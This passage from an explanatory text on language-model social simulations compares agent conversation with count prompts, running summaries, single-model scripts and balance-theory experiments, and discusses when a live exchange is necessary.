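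Agents changed their answers less often after the conversation than after the written count, which raised the odds of switching by a factor of about 1.5. The auditors think that the written count made the agent recognise a classic conformity experiment and behave as expected. But the agent might also have switched less after the conversation because it underestimated how many of the others agreed, or because the others argued badly for a wrong answer. Without people doing the same task, nobody can tell which version is more realistic. In the discussions that Chuang and colleagues studied, agents talked to one another and still moved towards their partners far more than people did.

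The other study, by De Marzo and colleagues, simulated how a friendship network grows. Agents join one at a time, and each newcomer picks up to three friends from a list showing everyone's name and number of friends. A few agents end up with very many friends. In the auditors' version, the newcomer has a short chat with every existing member, writes a one-sentence impression of each, and chooses friends from those impressions without seeing the friend counts.

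The two networks had similar broad shapes. In both, doubling the number of friends roughly halved the share of agents who had at least that many. The exponent that describes this pattern was 1.90 with the counts and 2.13 with the chats. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error was wide enough that the real difference could also be quite large.

If a researcher only needs to know that a few agents become very popular, the counts were a good substitute for conversation. A network of 300 agents takes 300 requests with the counts, but 44,850 conversations if every newcomer talks to everyone. The original study's 2,500 agents would need more than three million conversations, which is why the auditors stopped at 300. The agreement between the two methods doesn't show that newcomers learned from the chats who was popular, because some agents may simply have made a better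 impression on everyone, which could also produce a few agents with many friends. With the counts, the model also preferred certain names, so De Marzo and colleagues had to keep shuffling them.

### A running summary of the crowd

A count that the researcher invents doesn't change when the agents act. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MF-LLM*, let it change, and replaced the number with a written summary. They borrowed the idea from mean-field theory, which also lies behind the equation for the naming game. Two language models take turns. If $m_t$ is the summary at step $t$, $s_t^i$ describes person $i$ and $a_t^i$ is that person's post, then

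$$m_t=\mu(m_{t-1},s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad a_t^i\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid s_t^i,m_t)$$

The model $\mu$ reads the old summary and the latest posts and writes a new summary. The model $\pi$ reads the new summary and one person's description and writes that person's next post. Each step is a batch of conditional interviews, so the number of requests grows with the number of people rather than the number of pairs of people.

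Mi and colleagues tested this on Weibo, a Chinese social network, using real events such as a rumour about the hurdler Liu Xiang and an argument over raising the retirement age. They had another model label real and simulated posts by mood, stance and similar qualities, then compared the mix of labels step by step. The table shows the mismatch as KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

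| Model | Description and topic only | With recent posts | With popular posts | With running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.17 | 6.73 | 5.59 | 1.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 1.95 | 6.44 | 3.81 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 0.65 |

The first column of results is for isolated interviews. In seven cases out of eight, showing agents a few posts by others made the match worse than in the isolated interview. Adding real social information can therefore make a simulation less accurate, probably because the agents give too much weight to the few posts they see. The running summary gave a better match than the isolated interview with every model. Fine-tuning both models on real posts brought the smallest one's score down to 0.51, 47% below its isolated score.

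Part of the summary's advantage may come from the opening steps, when the program builds it from real posts. Forecasts of the rumour were more accurate the later they started, and one that began at step 70 put the rumour's share at 0.645, against a true figure of 0.643. Small early errors can also accumulate, because each summary depends on posts that depended on the previous summary. Mi and colleagues also simulated official attempts to stop the rumour. One attempt at step 34 slowed it only temporarily, and a second at step 80 worked. There are no real events to check these results against.

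A summary also gives everyone the same view of the crowd, so it leaves out friendships, which mattered so much in Danforth's riot simulations. It can leave out unusual people as well. If a summary described Granovetter's evenly spaced crowd as calm after the first broken window, it would be accurate about 99 of the 100 people, but it would prevent the riot.

### One model writing every part

Another way to avoid running separate agents is to have one model write the whole conversation. This takes one request, and the result reads well. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with conversation between separate agents in SOTOPIA, a set of 90 social situations for 40 invented characters with private goals. In one situation, a seller wants $100 for an antique chair and the buyer's secret goal is to pay $80.

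They ran each situation in three ways. In the script version, one model had all the information and wrote both parts. In the agent version, two instances took turns, and each was given only its own character's goal and secrets. In the third version, two instances took turns, and each was given both characters' goals and secrets.

The scripted characters reached their goals more often. When two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common, the scripted characters named the friend 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for the separate agents. The model writing the script had access to both lists of friends, so its characters did not need to search for the one they shared.

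When one model scripted both sides of a bargaining conversation, 94% of the conversations ended in a sale, compared with 30% when separate agents negotiated. Letting the separate agents see each other's goals did not close the gap, so knowing the other side's goals explains at most part of it. A model writing both characters also seems to steer them towards a happy ending.

Human judges found the scripts more natural, mainly because the separate agents were long-winded. This makes it tempting to use scripts, even though they are less realistic. After GPT-3.5 was trained on scripts, separate agents running on it agreed a sale 93% of the time but were hardly better at finding the mutual friend. They had learned from the scripts to name someone straight away, but without the other character's list they were only guessing.

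The models in this comparison, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, are out of date, and newer ones probably bargain better in separate roles. But any model that writes both parts still has access to both secrets. Papers can also be unclear about which method they used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Smallville, the town with the Valentine's Day party, to learn that its first version scripted its conversations. News of the party may therefore have passed between agents more easily than it would have between separate instances.

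### Friends, enemies and a giveaway question

Later work shows that telling agents too much can distort even an unscripted simulation. A theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider predicts that relationships among three people drift towards balance; for instance, the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. In a study by Cisneros-Velarde, each agent received a full list of who liked whom and then said whether it would feel positive or negative about the others. *The PIMMUR Principles* includes a rerun of this study with Llama 3, starting from each of the 64 possible patterns of liking among three agents. After ten rounds, 60.7% of the groups were balanced.

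In the auditors' version, the agents had names and personalities, talked to one another, and had to infer who was on good terms with whom. They described their feelings in their own words. Only 34.4% of the groups ended up balanced. An agent whose two friends were enemies often remarked on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both.

When the auditors changed one feature at a time, adding conversation alone made a negligible difference. The balanced share fell by 14 points with varied personalities and by 26 with prompts that hid the theory. Some of the fall may also come from the measurement, because a program now had to judge from free text whether a feeling was positive. The original questions had apparently revealed which theory was under test, and a better-worded conditional interview might have removed most of the problem without any conversation.

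### When an exchange is necessary

A conditional interview works best when the real influence also reaches people as a small amount of information. Visitors to Music Lab learned about one another only from download counts, so a prompt that shows the counts includes everything they knew about each other. The counts have to come from earlier simulated visitors, because a researcher who invents them will learn how visitors react to a popular song but not which song becomes popular. Prices, queues, published polls and the number of neighbours with a new product should work in much the same way.

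For the hospital march, the researcher could ask each of the 1,000 residents about ten crowd sizes, which takes 10,000 questions. She could then rerun the week as often as she liked, with different friendships and different people starting, to see whether turnout always settles at the same level. She might find that the connections matter little. In the human experiment that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated with agents, cooperation settled at similar levels on both networks, although theory had suggested that the uneven one would encourage it.

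But residents may march because of something a neighbour tells them. In the leaflet example, support fell because nurses knew about the cut in ambulance crews. If the researcher already knows about the cut, she can add it to the question and measure its effect on everybody. When agents who hold different facts talk to each other, they can raise arguments she hasn't thought of and so couldn't have included in a table. Other agents then have to decide whether to believe those arguments and pass them on.

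Tables can capture some kinds of bargaining. A seller can say in advance the lowest price she would accept, which is all a take-it-or-leave-it offer requires. Haggling is harder to capture because she may change that price if a buyer offers to collect the chair today. The order of events can also matter. Vaid's agents reacted differently to a warning depending on whether the system had already accepted the cheat, so a prompt that listed the events without their order could give the wrong answer.

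A researcher who isn't sure which kind of case she has can run some groups live, as Flint and colleagues did. For the march, she might simulate ten neighbourhoods with a working chat and compare their turnout with the figure she calculated from the tables. If the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the transcripts may show what residents told one another besides crowd sizes, and she can add that to the next version of the question.
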